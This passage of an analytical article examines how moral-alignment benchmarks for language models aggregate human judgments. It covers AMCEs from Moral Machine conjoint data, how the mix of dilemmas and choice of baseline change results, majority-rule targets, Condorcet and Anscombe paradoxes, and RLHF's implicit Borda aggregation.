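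Acharya and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 1,191 people each judged three pairs of political candidates. The average effect of a candidate's gender was small and not statistically significant, but the method classified 83% of respondents as preferring women. Gender explained only about 3% of the variation in how much a typical respondent valued different candidates, while the policy agenda explained 66%. This resembles the handedness example, because most people shared a preference that rarely decided their choice.

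The average effect of describing a candidate as empathetic was also near zero, but in this case because respondents were split. The method classified 49% of them as favoring empathetic candidates and 51% as opposing them, with Democrats more favorable than Republicans.

The network gives the same values to everyone with the same recorded characteristics, so it estimates the average preference of similar people rather than each person's own. Suppose 60% of every demographic group favored the young and 40% favored the old, with equal intensity. The network would find an average preference for the young in every group and classify 100% of people as favoring the young.

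Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates understate how much people differ. They also note that the model leaves out interactions between attributes unless researchers add them, and that there is not yet a formal way to measure the uncertainty of figures like the 83%. The Moral Machine would be a difficult case because every demographic group favored the young on average, so the network might estimate that nearly everyone favors them.

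### Can the reversal happen in the Moral Machine?

The Moral Machine's figures are head-to-head contrasts, so we need to check whether the same problem affects them. For the five respondents, the answer depends on what else varies. If the young and the old are always in the same position, respondents spare the young 60% of the time and the contrast is +0.20. If position varies freely, they spare the young 45% of the time and the contrast is −0.10. (The AMCE of −1/15 is not exactly half of this because the calculation left out pairs of identical groups. Including them as even splits would make it −1/20.)

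When the young always face the old, the effect of age is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pooled decisions that spare the young. This is positive only when most of those decisions spare the young, so the Moral Machine's 0.49 shows that most decisions about age favored the young.

However, the option chosen in most decisions may not be the one most people prefer. The site's age dilemmas still varied in position, traffic signals and whether the car had to swerve, and any of these could have the same effect as position does in the example.

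The Moral Machine never set passengers against other passengers, so we leave out the dilemma between young and old passengers. If the other three dilemmas about age were equally common, our five respondents would spare the young in six of 15 decisions, a contrast of −0.20. If the young and the old were in the car equally often, the contrast would turn positive only if more than two-thirds of the dilemmas had pedestrians on both sides. The reversal is therefore possible with the site's pairings.

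It is much less plausible that a minority of respondents accounts for a large average effect than for a small one. Suppose that all respondents answered equally many dilemmas. Those who do not favor the young spare them at most half the time, so even if everyone else always spares them, at least 49% of respondents must favor the young to reach an overall rate of 74.5%. In general, the minimum share equals the average effect, which here is 49 percentage points.

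The smallest share of respondents who could have favored the young is just under half, and it would be that low only if about half of the respondents ignored age completely. So we can be fairly confident that most respondents favored the young. For letting the car stay on course, where the effect is 0.06, the minimum is only 6%. An effect of that size could come from a slight preference that most people share, or from a small group that always lets the car continue while everyone else is evenly divided.

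### Does the vote-share defense apply to moral judgments?

Imai concluded that the two teams differed over which quantity is more appropriate, not over methodology. He thought this "must be judged for a given application". The application here is setting a standard for how an AI model should respond to moral dilemmas.

Part of the defense also applies to moral dilemmas. Bansak and colleagues note that the AMCE measures an attribute's average effect on choices outside elections too. That average would help predict what a randomly chosen person would do in a randomly chosen dilemma.

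But this kind of prediction matters less in ethics than in politics. Vote shares affect who takes office, so a party has reason to care about an extra two points whether or not most voters like the attribute that produced them. Nobody adds up votes across moral dilemmas to decide a comparable outcome.

The handedness argument is also weaker here. It relies on the fact that real candidates rarely differ in only one respect, but in ethics we often want to know about such cases. For example, it is reasonable to ask whether it is better to save a young person than an old one if nothing else differs. Three of the five respondents would answer yes, and a negative AMCE would be a misleading summary of their views.

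Researchers who use AMCEs for moral judgments should therefore not assume that the sign shows what most people prefer. *MoCa* (2023), which compares language models with people on stories about causation and morality, treats an AMCE as inconclusive if its range of uncertainty includes zero. This is a sensible precaution against random error, but even a precise estimate well away from zero is an average over the pooled answers, and most people may lean the other way.

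Voting theorists disagree about whether a collective decision should depend on intensity at all. Maskin (2022) defends the Borda rule partly because it takes intensity into account. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this condition is stricter than necessary, and proves that the Borda rule is the only voting rule that satisfies a weaker version along with several other conditions. In *Balancing democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) compare voting rules by how far they can be expected to violate majority preference or neglect intensity, and find that majority rule does better than the Borda rule on this measure.

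Whether moral judgments should be weighted by intensity depends partly on what intensity means. It may be fair to give more weight to people who have more at stake or who are more certain. But respondents 1–3 have less influence on the question of age only because they care more about pedestrians, which seems a poor reason to give them less say.

However, we cannot ignore how people rank one consideration against another. Three of the five respondents prefer the young to the old when position is equal, and three prefer pedestrians to passengers when age is equal. These majority preferences conflict when old pedestrians face young passengers, although all five respondents would spare the pedestrians. The AMCEs match this unanimous choice, since being a pedestrian has an effect of about +0.27 and being young about −0.07. But the negative effect for being young also implies sparing old pedestrians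 over young ones, while three of the five respondents would spare the young.

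## Which scenarios and which people the average covers

*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) defines an AMCE as an average over both dilemmas and people. Calculating it therefore requires deciding how often each dilemma appears and how much each person counts. For the five respondents, the choice of how often each dilemma appeared was enough to determine whether the average favored the young or the old.

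### Why the mix of dilemmas changes the result

The profile distribution is how often each combination of attributes appears. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used a uniform distribution, which makes every combination equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their choice of distribution. Hainmueller and colleagues had suggested using the uniform distribution unless researchers had a strong reason to prefer another.

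The distribution matters when attributes interact. Suppose that only one attribute besides age varies, and call its levels *b*. If *p*(*b*) is how often each level appears, the AMCE of age is:

Σ *p*(*b*) × (effect of age when the other attribute is *b*)

If we switch to another distribution, *p\**, the AMCE changes by:

Σ [*p\**(*b*) − *p*(*b*)] × (effect of age when the other attribute is *b*)

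If age has the same effect at every level, this change is zero, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The change is large when the effect of age varies a lot between levels and the two distributions are far apart.

De la Cuesta and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of political candidates with 13 attributes, all drawn uniformly. Being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But two-thirds of the Republican candidates in the survey were neutral on abortion or pro-choice, compared with only three of 296 real Republican legislators.

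They then recalculated the effect using the characteristics of actual members of Congress. Being a woman lowered support for Republican candidates by 1.98 points and raised it for Democratic candidates by 5.69 points. Switching to realistic characteristics made little difference for presidential candidates, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes. Party alone explained less than a fifth of the difference between the uniform and Democratic figures for Congress. The rest came from many other attributes, including defense policy, which contributed about 1.6 points.

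De la Cuesta and colleagues produced these figures by fitting a model with every pairwise interaction to the original survey answers, then using it to simulate surveys with realistic candidates. When they calculated the effects directly from the original data, the estimates were similar but much less certain. With congressional and presidential candidates combined, both parties' ranges of uncertainty included zero. So the example is better evidence that the mix can matter than of how much it mattered here.

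### What would a realistic mix of moral dilemmas be?

The Moral Machine's figures also depend on its particular mix of dilemmas. Awad and colleagues generated dilemmas about number by drawing one to four characters for each side, then adding more to one side, up to a maximum of five. If each permitted number was equally likely, about 52% of these dilemmas had one extra character and 6% had four. The reported effect of number is an average over this mix, so a benchmark that always set five people against one would measure a different effect.

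If all pairings of children, adults and the elderly were equally likely, two-thirds of the age dilemmas with one person on each side would involve a child, and the proportion would be higher for larger groups. The status figure in the main analysis compares only homeless people with executives, although the site's status dilemmas also included criminals, doctors and pregnant women.

Copying real accidents would make the mix more realistic, but Awad and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often drivers face such dilemmas. Drivers who die cannot report one, and survivors may not have realized they were in one. Awad and colleagues argue that we need ethical guidelines for these cases however rare they are. That is true of a rule for a particular dilemma, but an average over dilemmas still depends on how common each kind is relative to the others.

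It is also unclear why a language model's test should copy traffic accidents at all. If the model gives advice, the relevant mix would be the moral questions its users ask, few of which involve choosing between pedestrians. Another drawback of a realistic mix is that it gives little weight to rare cases, including those where a bad choice would do the most harm.

De la Cuesta and colleagues allow the target distribution to differ from the real world. They reanalyzed an experiment by Peterson on how much voters favor candidates of their own party, using two hypothetical settings in which voters saw each fact about a candidate other than party either 20% or 80% of the time. Moral benchmarks could similarly report the effect of age under several mixes, such as one with few children and one with many. The choice of mix matters only if the effect changes much from one mix to another, in which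 case a single number is misleading.

### When people and models answer different dilemmas

Suppose people spare the younger group 60 percentage points more often than the older one when the dilemma involves a child, but only 20 points more often when it does not. Model A's age effect is 40 points in both kinds of dilemma, and Model B's is 20.

| | Child involved | No child involved | Average if half involve a child | Average if a tenth involve a child |
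|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model A matches people perfectly on a test where half of the dilemmas involve a child, but Model B is closer to people if only a tenth do. Neither model's answers change between the two tests.

The problem is worse if people and models see different mixes. If the human figure comes from the first mix and the benchmark tests models on the second, a model that copied people exactly in every dilemma would score 0.24 against a target of 0.40. Model A, which matches people in neither kind of dilemma, would get a perfect score.

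Reweighting the human data can correct such a mismatch if the data include enough dilemmas of each kind. To move from the first mix to the second, we would multiply each decision about a child by 0.2 (a tenth divided by a half) and each of the others by 1.8. These unequal weights would make the estimate about as precise as if we had only 61% of the decisions. The loss of precision hardly matters with the Moral Machine's millions of decisions on age. But reweighting can't tell us how people would answer dilemmas that the site never showed.

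Ng and Kasneci faced this problem when they turned the Moral Machine's fatal dilemmas into decisions about whom a robot should help first. They acknowledge the risk of a "portability trap", in which a tool designed for one social setting fails in another. They argue that only the order of the countries needs to carry over, not the size of each preference. This is a weaker assumption, but the order could also change if the new setting affects countries differently. For example, Japan might favor the young less than Mexico does in fatal crashes but more in classrooms.

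Some of their scenarios also change the attribute being compared. Their status dilemmas set a CEO against a homeless patient, a science champion against an ordinary student, and a celebrity against an ordinary traveler. Only the first resembles the comparison behind the Moral Machine's status figure. One age dilemma sets a young unemployed adult against an older adult with chronic needs, so a model might choose the older person because of need rather than age.

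Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, avoided a mismatch by giving models the same profiles that human respondents had seen. They repeated six published studies with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and gave the model the demographic details of each respondent it stood in for. The models often came close to people on how frequently they chose each attribute level, and sometimes on the direction of effects. They matched people much less well on which combinations of attributes they chose, the size of effects and differences between subgroups. Because the models may have seen the published results in training, Hung and colleagues treat the agreement they found as an upper bound.

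### What the dilemma leaves out

The choice of attributes to mention matters, as does how often each level appears. In an example from Humphreys (2026), *Taking the con out of conjoints and other musings*, an option's quality depends on having two features, B and C. A third feature, A, contributes nothing, but every option with A also has B. Respondents know how often the features occur together and use the features they are told about to guess the others.

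- If respondents learn only about A, its presence raises the chance of high quality from 25% to 50%.
- If they also learn that the option has B, the presence of A lowers the chance from 75% to 50%, because among options with B, those with A are less likely to have C.
- If they learn about both B and C, A makes no difference.

The apparent effect of A is therefore +0.25, −0.25 or 0, depending on what else the survey includes, and each value correctly answers a different question.

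People could make similar guesses in moral dilemmas. Someone who spares a child over a pensioner may be assuming that the child has more years left to live. If the dilemma said that both had five years to live, the preference might shrink or disappear. A model might make different guesses than people do from the same description, and its preference for the child could then differ from theirs even if it weighed years of life as they do.

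### Comparing groups when there is no neutral baseline

Researchers often compare AMCEs between groups, such as people from different countries. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2020) showed that these comparisons can depend on the reference category, the level against which the other levels are measured. The choice of reference category is usually arbitrary, but it can reverse the apparent difference between two groups.

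Suppose a survey includes children, adults and the elderly, all equally common and paired at random. In Country X, people spare a child over an adult 70% of the time, an adult over an elderly person 70%, and a child over an elderly person 90%. In Country Y, the figures are 60%, 60% and 70%. If we count pairs of the same age as even splits, we get these results:

| | Country X | Country Y | X minus Y |
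|---|---|---|---|
| How often people spare children | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| How often people spare adults | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| How often people spare the elderly | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| AMCE of being an adult, relative to a child | −20 points | −10 points | −10 points |
| AMCE of being an adult, relative to an elderly person | +20 points | +10 points | +10 points |

Country X and Country Y both spare adults half of the time, but they differ in how they treat children and the elderly. The AMCE for adults also depends on this difference, because it compares adults with a baseline group. Country X therefore seems less favorable to adults than Country Y when the baseline is children, and more favorable when it is the elderly.

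The first three rows are marginal means, which do not need a baseline. Leeper and colleagues recommend them for describing and comparing groups.

Marginal means still depend on the mix of opponents. If 60% of opponents were children and the rest were split evenly between adults and the elderly, people would spare adults 42% of the time in Country X and 46% in Country Y. People in the two countries would spare adults equally often only if children and the elderly were equally common as opponents.

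The Moral Machine's nine headline figures mostly avoid the baseline problem because each compares only two levels. Swapping the baseline reverses the sign for every group, so the same group still has the stronger preference. But Awad and colleagues also reported figures for individual characters, using an ordinary adult as the baseline. For example, people were 15 points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. Comparing countries on these figures could cause the same confusion as in the table.

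### Choosing and rating can give different answers

Treger (2025) argues in *Changing the lens* that the results of conjoint experiments depend on both the estimand and the type of answer respondents give. Many studies use or report only forced choices, not ratings.

Suppose 80 out of 100 people consider two outcomes equally acceptable, while the other 20 think it better to spare the young. The average rating will favor the young only slightly. Under forced choice, the 80 have to pick a side. If they split evenly, 60% of all choices will favor the young, but if they all break the tie in favor of the young, 100% will, even though the ratings are the same in both cases.

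One precaution is to collect both forced choices and ratings. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports AMCEs and marginal means from forced choices, and uses a five-point acceptability rating to check whether the results depend on the answer format. Asking people to rank several options, however, does not change the estimand. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) prove that estimates from rankings are equivalent to the usual AMCE, so rankings can be used to make those estimates more precise.

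### Who answered, and how much each person counts

The Moral Machine's respondents chose to visit the site, so they may differ from other people in ways that affect their answers. Awad and colleagues launched it in English and later added nine languages, but many people speak none of the ten. Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. But the optional demographic survey was added four months after launch, and only about a fifth of respondents completed it. Even with complete data, weighting by age and education would not correct for whatever made people want to answer questions about self-driving cars.

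The global figures pool decisions, so a country that contributed more decisions has more influence. Awad and colleagues analyzed 130 countries, with between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. If people in each country answered the same number of dilemmas, the largest sample would have over 4,400 times as much influence as the smallest. Within a country, people who completed several sessions also count for more than those who completed one.

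There are at least three ways to average an effect across two countries. Suppose Country P has 400,000 respondents, 100 million inhabitants and an age effect of 0.60, while Country Q has 10,000 respondents, 1 billion inhabitants and an age effect of 0.20.

- Weighting by respondents gives 0.59.
- Counting each country equally gives 0.40.
- Weighting by population gives about 0.24.

Weighting by respondents is hard to justify as a moral standard, because a country's influence then depends on how popular the site is there. The alternatives are to weight by population, which treats people equally, or to count every country equally. If a model mainly serves one country, that country's own average may be more relevant than any of these three averages.

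Awad and colleagues weighted countries equally when grouping them into clusters, regardless of population. The clusters broadly match an existing map of cultural values, and the Western cluster contains separate groups of Scandinavian and English-speaking countries. This makes it less likely that the differences between countries are just noise, but it does not show that the respondents represented their countries.

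Ng and Kasneci report that all 117 countries with published scores preferred to save more people, younger people and people of higher status. A global average therefore gets the direction of these three preferences right for all these countries, but it can still be far from the strength of a particular country's preference. Differences between demographic groups were modest. For example, men's preference for sparing women was 0.06 weaker than women's.

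A global average hides much more when groups disagree about direction. Suppose half of the world has an effect of +0.40 for letting the car stay on course, and the other half has an effect of −0.28. The average is 0.06, the same as the Moral Machine's figure. A model with an effect of 0.06 would match this target but be 0.34 away from both groups. A model that copied the first group would miss the target by 0.34, but its average distance from the two groups would also be 0.34 (0 from the first and 0.68 from the second). Matching the global average therefore brings a model no closer to the groups on this measure. With squared distances, the model at 0.06 would do better, because squaring penalizes large gaps more heavily.

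### Does a benchmark describe preferences or estimate effects?

A conjoint experiment can describe something people already have, such as a preference or a decision rule, or it can estimate what would happen if some feature of the world changed (Humphreys 2025, *Survey experiments*). Researchers often write about "the effect" of an attribute even when they want to know about preferences.

Humphreys uses an abstract example to show how far apart the two can be. Here we use candidates' experience and competence as its attributes. Voters care only about competence and choose at random between equally competent candidates. Half of all candidates are competent. A survey that varies experience while holding competence fixed finds an AMCE of zero for experience.

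Suppose that experience makes 60% of candidates competent, while the other 40% would be competent or incompetent regardless. Giving a candidate experience would then raise their chance of winning a vote by 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percentage points. The survey correctly measures how voters judge candidates, but it does not measure how much experience would help a candidate in a real election, even if the candidates in the survey have a realistic mix of attributes.

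A moral alignment benchmark is usually closer to the descriptive purpose, because it compares how people and a model judge the same dilemmas. Its results do not show how a robot would treat real children and pensioners, who differ in many ways that a short description leaves out.

If the purpose is descriptive, a random experiment may not be the best method. To find out what rule an AI model uses, for example, Humphreys suggests inspecting the system directly or asking it many questions. A benchmark could put all 8,300 or so of the Moral Machine's age dilemmas to a model instead of drawing a sample. Researchers can also ask people directly. The Moral Machine's optional survey had visitors use sliders to state their preference on each of the nine attributes, although people may not describe accurately how they would choose.

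Under Humphreys's distinction, a person's or model's rule determines a choice in every dilemma, common or rare, while an AMCE summarizes that rule for one particular mix of dilemmas. With enough answers, a benchmark could compare people and models on each kind of dilemma separately. Combining those comparisons into one score would still require deciding how much each kind should count.

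## Majority rule as the target

The majority target treats the option most people choose in a dilemma as the right answer. A benchmark could instead apply majority rule to attributes, such as age. The attribute majority is the level of an attribute, such as young rather than old, that most people favor when nothing else differs.

We should distinguish the majority target from attribute majorities because attribute majorities can conflict. They conflicted for the five respondents when old pedestrians faced young passengers, so they don't determine whom to spare in that case, whereas the majority target is to spare the pedestrians.

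Nine majorities, one for each attribute, would cover the whole Moral Machine. Scoring models against the majority on each dilemma would require several answers per dilemma, and most of the site's dilemmas about sparing more or fewer lives had at most one.

### From votes to labels

When a benchmark has a fixed list of written cases, its makers can collect several answers to each. ETHICS is one such benchmark, and it covers commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Each of its cases has a single label, such as "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", and a model normally scores a point for matching it.

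In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 500 ETHICS cases. Three people judged each case, and the majority's answer became the label. A case gets the same label whether the vote is 3–0 or 2–1, so a model's score does not depend on how divided people were.

A small panel can also get the majority wrong. If 60% of a population would call an act wrong, a majority vote of three people chosen at random will produce the opposite label about 35% of the time. If 51% would call it wrong, the vote will produce the opposite label nearly half the time.

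### The case for majority rule

A majority vote counts each person once, and it gives a clear answer whenever there are two options and no tie. Adding a third option cannot change which of the original two the majority prefers.

In *Elections and Strategic Voting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2019) turn these advantages into a formal argument. They require a voting rule to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, to produce one winner, and never to choose a candidate if everyone prefers the same rival. They also require independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing a losing candidate must not change the winner.

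They define majority rule as choosing the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. They prove that it meets all these conditions as long as voters' preferences cannot form a cycle, a problem explained below. If any other voting rule based only on people's rankings meets the conditions for some range of preferences, majority rule does too.

Maskin also wrote the 2022 defense of the Borda rule, and the two arguments differ mainly over the condition on irrelevant alternatives. Dasgupta and Maskin drop that condition but require that voters never gain by misreporting their preferences. They show that with three candidates, each of whom could come second in someone's ranking, only majority rule and the Borda rule can still qualify.

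Nitzan and Nitzan mention a different justification, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely than not to be right, and people err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But this assumes that the question has a right answer, and a bias that most people share would make the majority reliably wrong.

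### Narrow majorities and cycles

A majority target gives a 51% majority the same weight as a 99% majority. Suppose a benchmark has one dilemma of each kind. A model that disagrees with only the 99% majority scores 50%, and so does a model that disagrees with only the 51% majority. But on average, 26% of people agree with the first model's answers and 74% agree with the second's.

Majorities can also contradict one another. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people and three colors. If we replace the colors with people to spare, the rankings are:

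- Ana: child, doctor, pregnant woman
- Bob: pregnant woman, child, doctor
- Carla: doctor, pregnant woman, child

Suppose three people each rank a child, a doctor and a pregnant woman by whom they would spare first, and that by two votes to one they would spare the child over the doctor, the doctor over the pregnant woman, and the pregnant woman over the child. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which is inconsistent even though each person's ranking is consistent. If the majority answers are used as labels, a model that ranks the three characters consistently can match at most two of the three labels, so a perfect score requires inconsistent answers.

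Some kinds of disagreement do not produce cycles. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people to design a system that would let a car decide by a simulated vote. They considered two standard models of choice, in which each option has a typical value and people's judgments scatter around it in the same way for every option. They proved that in both models, the option with the highest typical value wins under all the common voting rules, including the Borda rule and rules based on majority contests.

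If people disagree only because their judgments are noisy, it makes little difference whether we choose the winner by majority or by Borda score, but the choice matters when people belong to groups with different priorities.

### When most people disagree with most of the majorities

Attribute majorities have a different problem, known as Anscombe's paradox. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer illustrate it with five voters and three yes-or-no issues in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. Here we use three moral attributes as the issues.

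| Person | Favors the young | Favors pedestrians | Favors people crossing legally | Agrees with the majority on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| B | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| C | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| E | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

Each column has three yeses and two noes, so the target favors the young, pedestrians and people crossing legally. But A, B and C each disagree with two of these three majorities. If the five people cared equally about each attribute and voted on all three preferences together, they would reject them by three votes to two. They would accept the three opposite preferences by the same margin.

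Under the rule of three-fourths, which Baharav and colleagues extend, the paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least 75%. The majorities in the table average 60%.

The Moral Machine's majorities also average less than 75%. About 80% of decisions favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and 74.5% favored the young, but only 55% favored pedestrians over passengers and 53% favored staying on course. The other four effects were weaker than the one for age, so the average across all nine attributes is at most about 71%. The comparison is rough because these are shares of decisions rather than of people. It shows only that the rule cannot exclude the paradox, not that the paradox occurs in the data.

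The problem can get worse when people weight the attributes differently. If everyone uses the same weights, at least one package always matches the majority on attributes carrying more than half of the total weight and does not lose a vote against its opposite. Baharav and colleagues show that this guarantee fails with as few as two different sets of weights. The packages that do not lose such a vote may then be very far from the attribute majorities.

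### Does a majority target silence minorities?

If the same group is outvoted in every dilemma, its views have no effect on a majority target. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine a related risk in Noothigattu and colleagues' system. That system represents each person's moral views as a list of weights on attributes and averages the lists, so it does not use majority rule directly.

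Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members all agree with their own group. They then ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Let *α* be the minority's share of the population and *φ* the angle between the two groups' weights, so that a larger angle means more disagreement. The angle between the average and the majority's weights is then:

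arctan[*α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)]

Dividing this by *φ* gives the share of disputes that the minority wins. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas (*φ* = 90°), and about 13% if they disagree on five-sixths (*φ* = 150°). Averaging therefore gives the minority less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree on more dilemmas.

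A majority target would give this minority nothing in either case. Feffer and colleagues make the same point about a method that takes the median of each weight instead of the average. More than half of the people have the majority's weights, so the median always equals those weights.

The minority can also lose its share under averaging, because people can exaggerate their views to pull the average toward them. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such exaggeration settles into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a website about self-driving cars have little reason to exaggerate, but they might if they knew their answers would control a product.

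Defenders of majority rule can reply that any single answer to a contested dilemma overrules someone, and that the majority's answer overrules the fewest people. They can add that people do not form two fixed blocs, so someone who is outvoted on age may be in the majority on law. Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniform groups only to simplify the analysis, and that the problems remain when views vary within groups. Changing coalitions are also not enough to protect people. In Anscombe's paradox, A, B and C are each in the majority on one attribute but lose on most attributes.

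Majority rule also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that including the information makes 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off. Users would gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% would vote against including it.

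The Borda rule would not help here, because it gives the same result as majority rule when there are only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's choices between pairs of options can always identify which option has the higher average benefit. To take stakes into account, a benchmark would need other information, such as ratings. However, giving more weight to strong preferences risks giving extremists more influence.

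Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is to pick a person at random and follow that person's views. This would let a 30% minority prevail in 30% of disputes and give nobody a reason to lie, but critics think it leaves too much to chance for important decisions. The other is to have people deliberate before they vote, which might change their views or reveal a compromise. A benchmark could use either, but deliberation would make the human judgments much more expensive to collect.

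### Matching the answer but not the reason

A majority label also leaves out why people gave their answers. Machidon and colleagues tested whether models that match the labels also give similar reasons. They used 500 cases, 100 from each part of ETHICS, chosen because they seemed to require moral judgment rather than just common knowledge. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and seven models answered the same questions.

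The models did very well when scored against the majority label. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched it in 88% to 89% of cases, and Gemma 27B, the best of the four open models, matched it in 86%. The human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

For commonsense morality, duties and justice, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. When they could choose several moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles that both sides chose by the number that either side chose. When they could choose only one reason, the researchers measured how often both sides chose the same one. The last column includes the open models.

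| Reasons compared | Among annotators | Among the three leading models | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason in cases about duties | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason in justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, but the gap was small for the choice of principles. Overlap on principles was low mostly because people also disagree about reasons.

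The evidence of a difference is clearer in the cases about duties. In one, a person asked about paying at a toll booth replies that there is no need to pay because the car is stolen. All three annotators and all seven models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the duty cases, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 38% of the time, while the models chose "morally wrong" about 56% of the time.

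Models with almost the same score could also differ in their reasons. Claude and Gemini matched 88.9% and 88.7% of the labels, but Gemini's reasons were much further from the human pattern than Claude's.

This is good evidence that a majority score can miss differences in stated reasons. It is weaker evidence about people in general, since the five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds. A model's stated reasons may also not be what produced its answer.

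### Reward learning uses the Borda rule

Majority scores can also conflict with how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. People may disagree about which response is better, but the reward model usually gives each response only one score.

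Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this process ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Here *r* is the reward. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the result. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Since a response with a higher reward always has a higher average predicted win rate, ranking responses by reward is the same as ranking them by how often people preferred them.

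Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with five people choosing a favorite color. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Red against blue | 2–3 |
| Red against green | 5–0 |
| Blue against green | 3–2 |

Red gets seven votes in total, blue gets six and green gets two. Red therefore has the highest Borda score, although three of the five people rank blue first. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to these votes and set green's reward to 0, red's reward is about 1.55 and blue's is about 1.24. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

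Green affects the result even though it loses to both of the other colors. Without it, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The two people who like red best also have a reason to exaggerate their dislike of blue. If they had ranked blue second and green third, blue would have won by eight points to seven.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this in an experiment. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. After RLHF, the model almost always chose red, but when they removed green from the comparisons, it almost always chose blue.

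A majority score would mark red as wrong even though the training worked as designed, because the training did not use majority rule. A low score could therefore mean either that the model failed to learn from people's choices or that it learned them well but combined them differently. A target based on AMCEs is closer to this kind of training because it also adds up pairwise wins.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, which limits how far the result applies to real models. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a reward model whose scores are constrained can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the other.

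Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue would come first. We therefore need to know how the developer handled disagreement to tell whether a majority score matches a model's training.

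### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models to follow a different majority-based rule, the maximal lottery. It gives each option a probability instead of always choosing one winner. Let *M*(*a*, *b*) be the share of people who prefer *a* to *b* minus the share who prefer *b* to *a*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*:

Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*b*) *M*(*a*, *b*) ≥ 0

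If we draw one option from the maximal lottery *p* and another from any other lottery *q*, the average majority margin never favors *q*. When one option beats every other option head to head, the maximal lottery always selects it. In the color example, that option is blue, whether or not green is available. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the lottery gives the child, the doctor and the pregnant woman a one-third chance each, which avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily.

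A method called Nash learning from human feedback can train a model to approximate this rule. It works from the pairwise preferences without turning them into a single reward for each response. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a method of this type, their model chose blue almost every time in the five-person example. With cyclic preferences, it chose each color about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF settled on one color.

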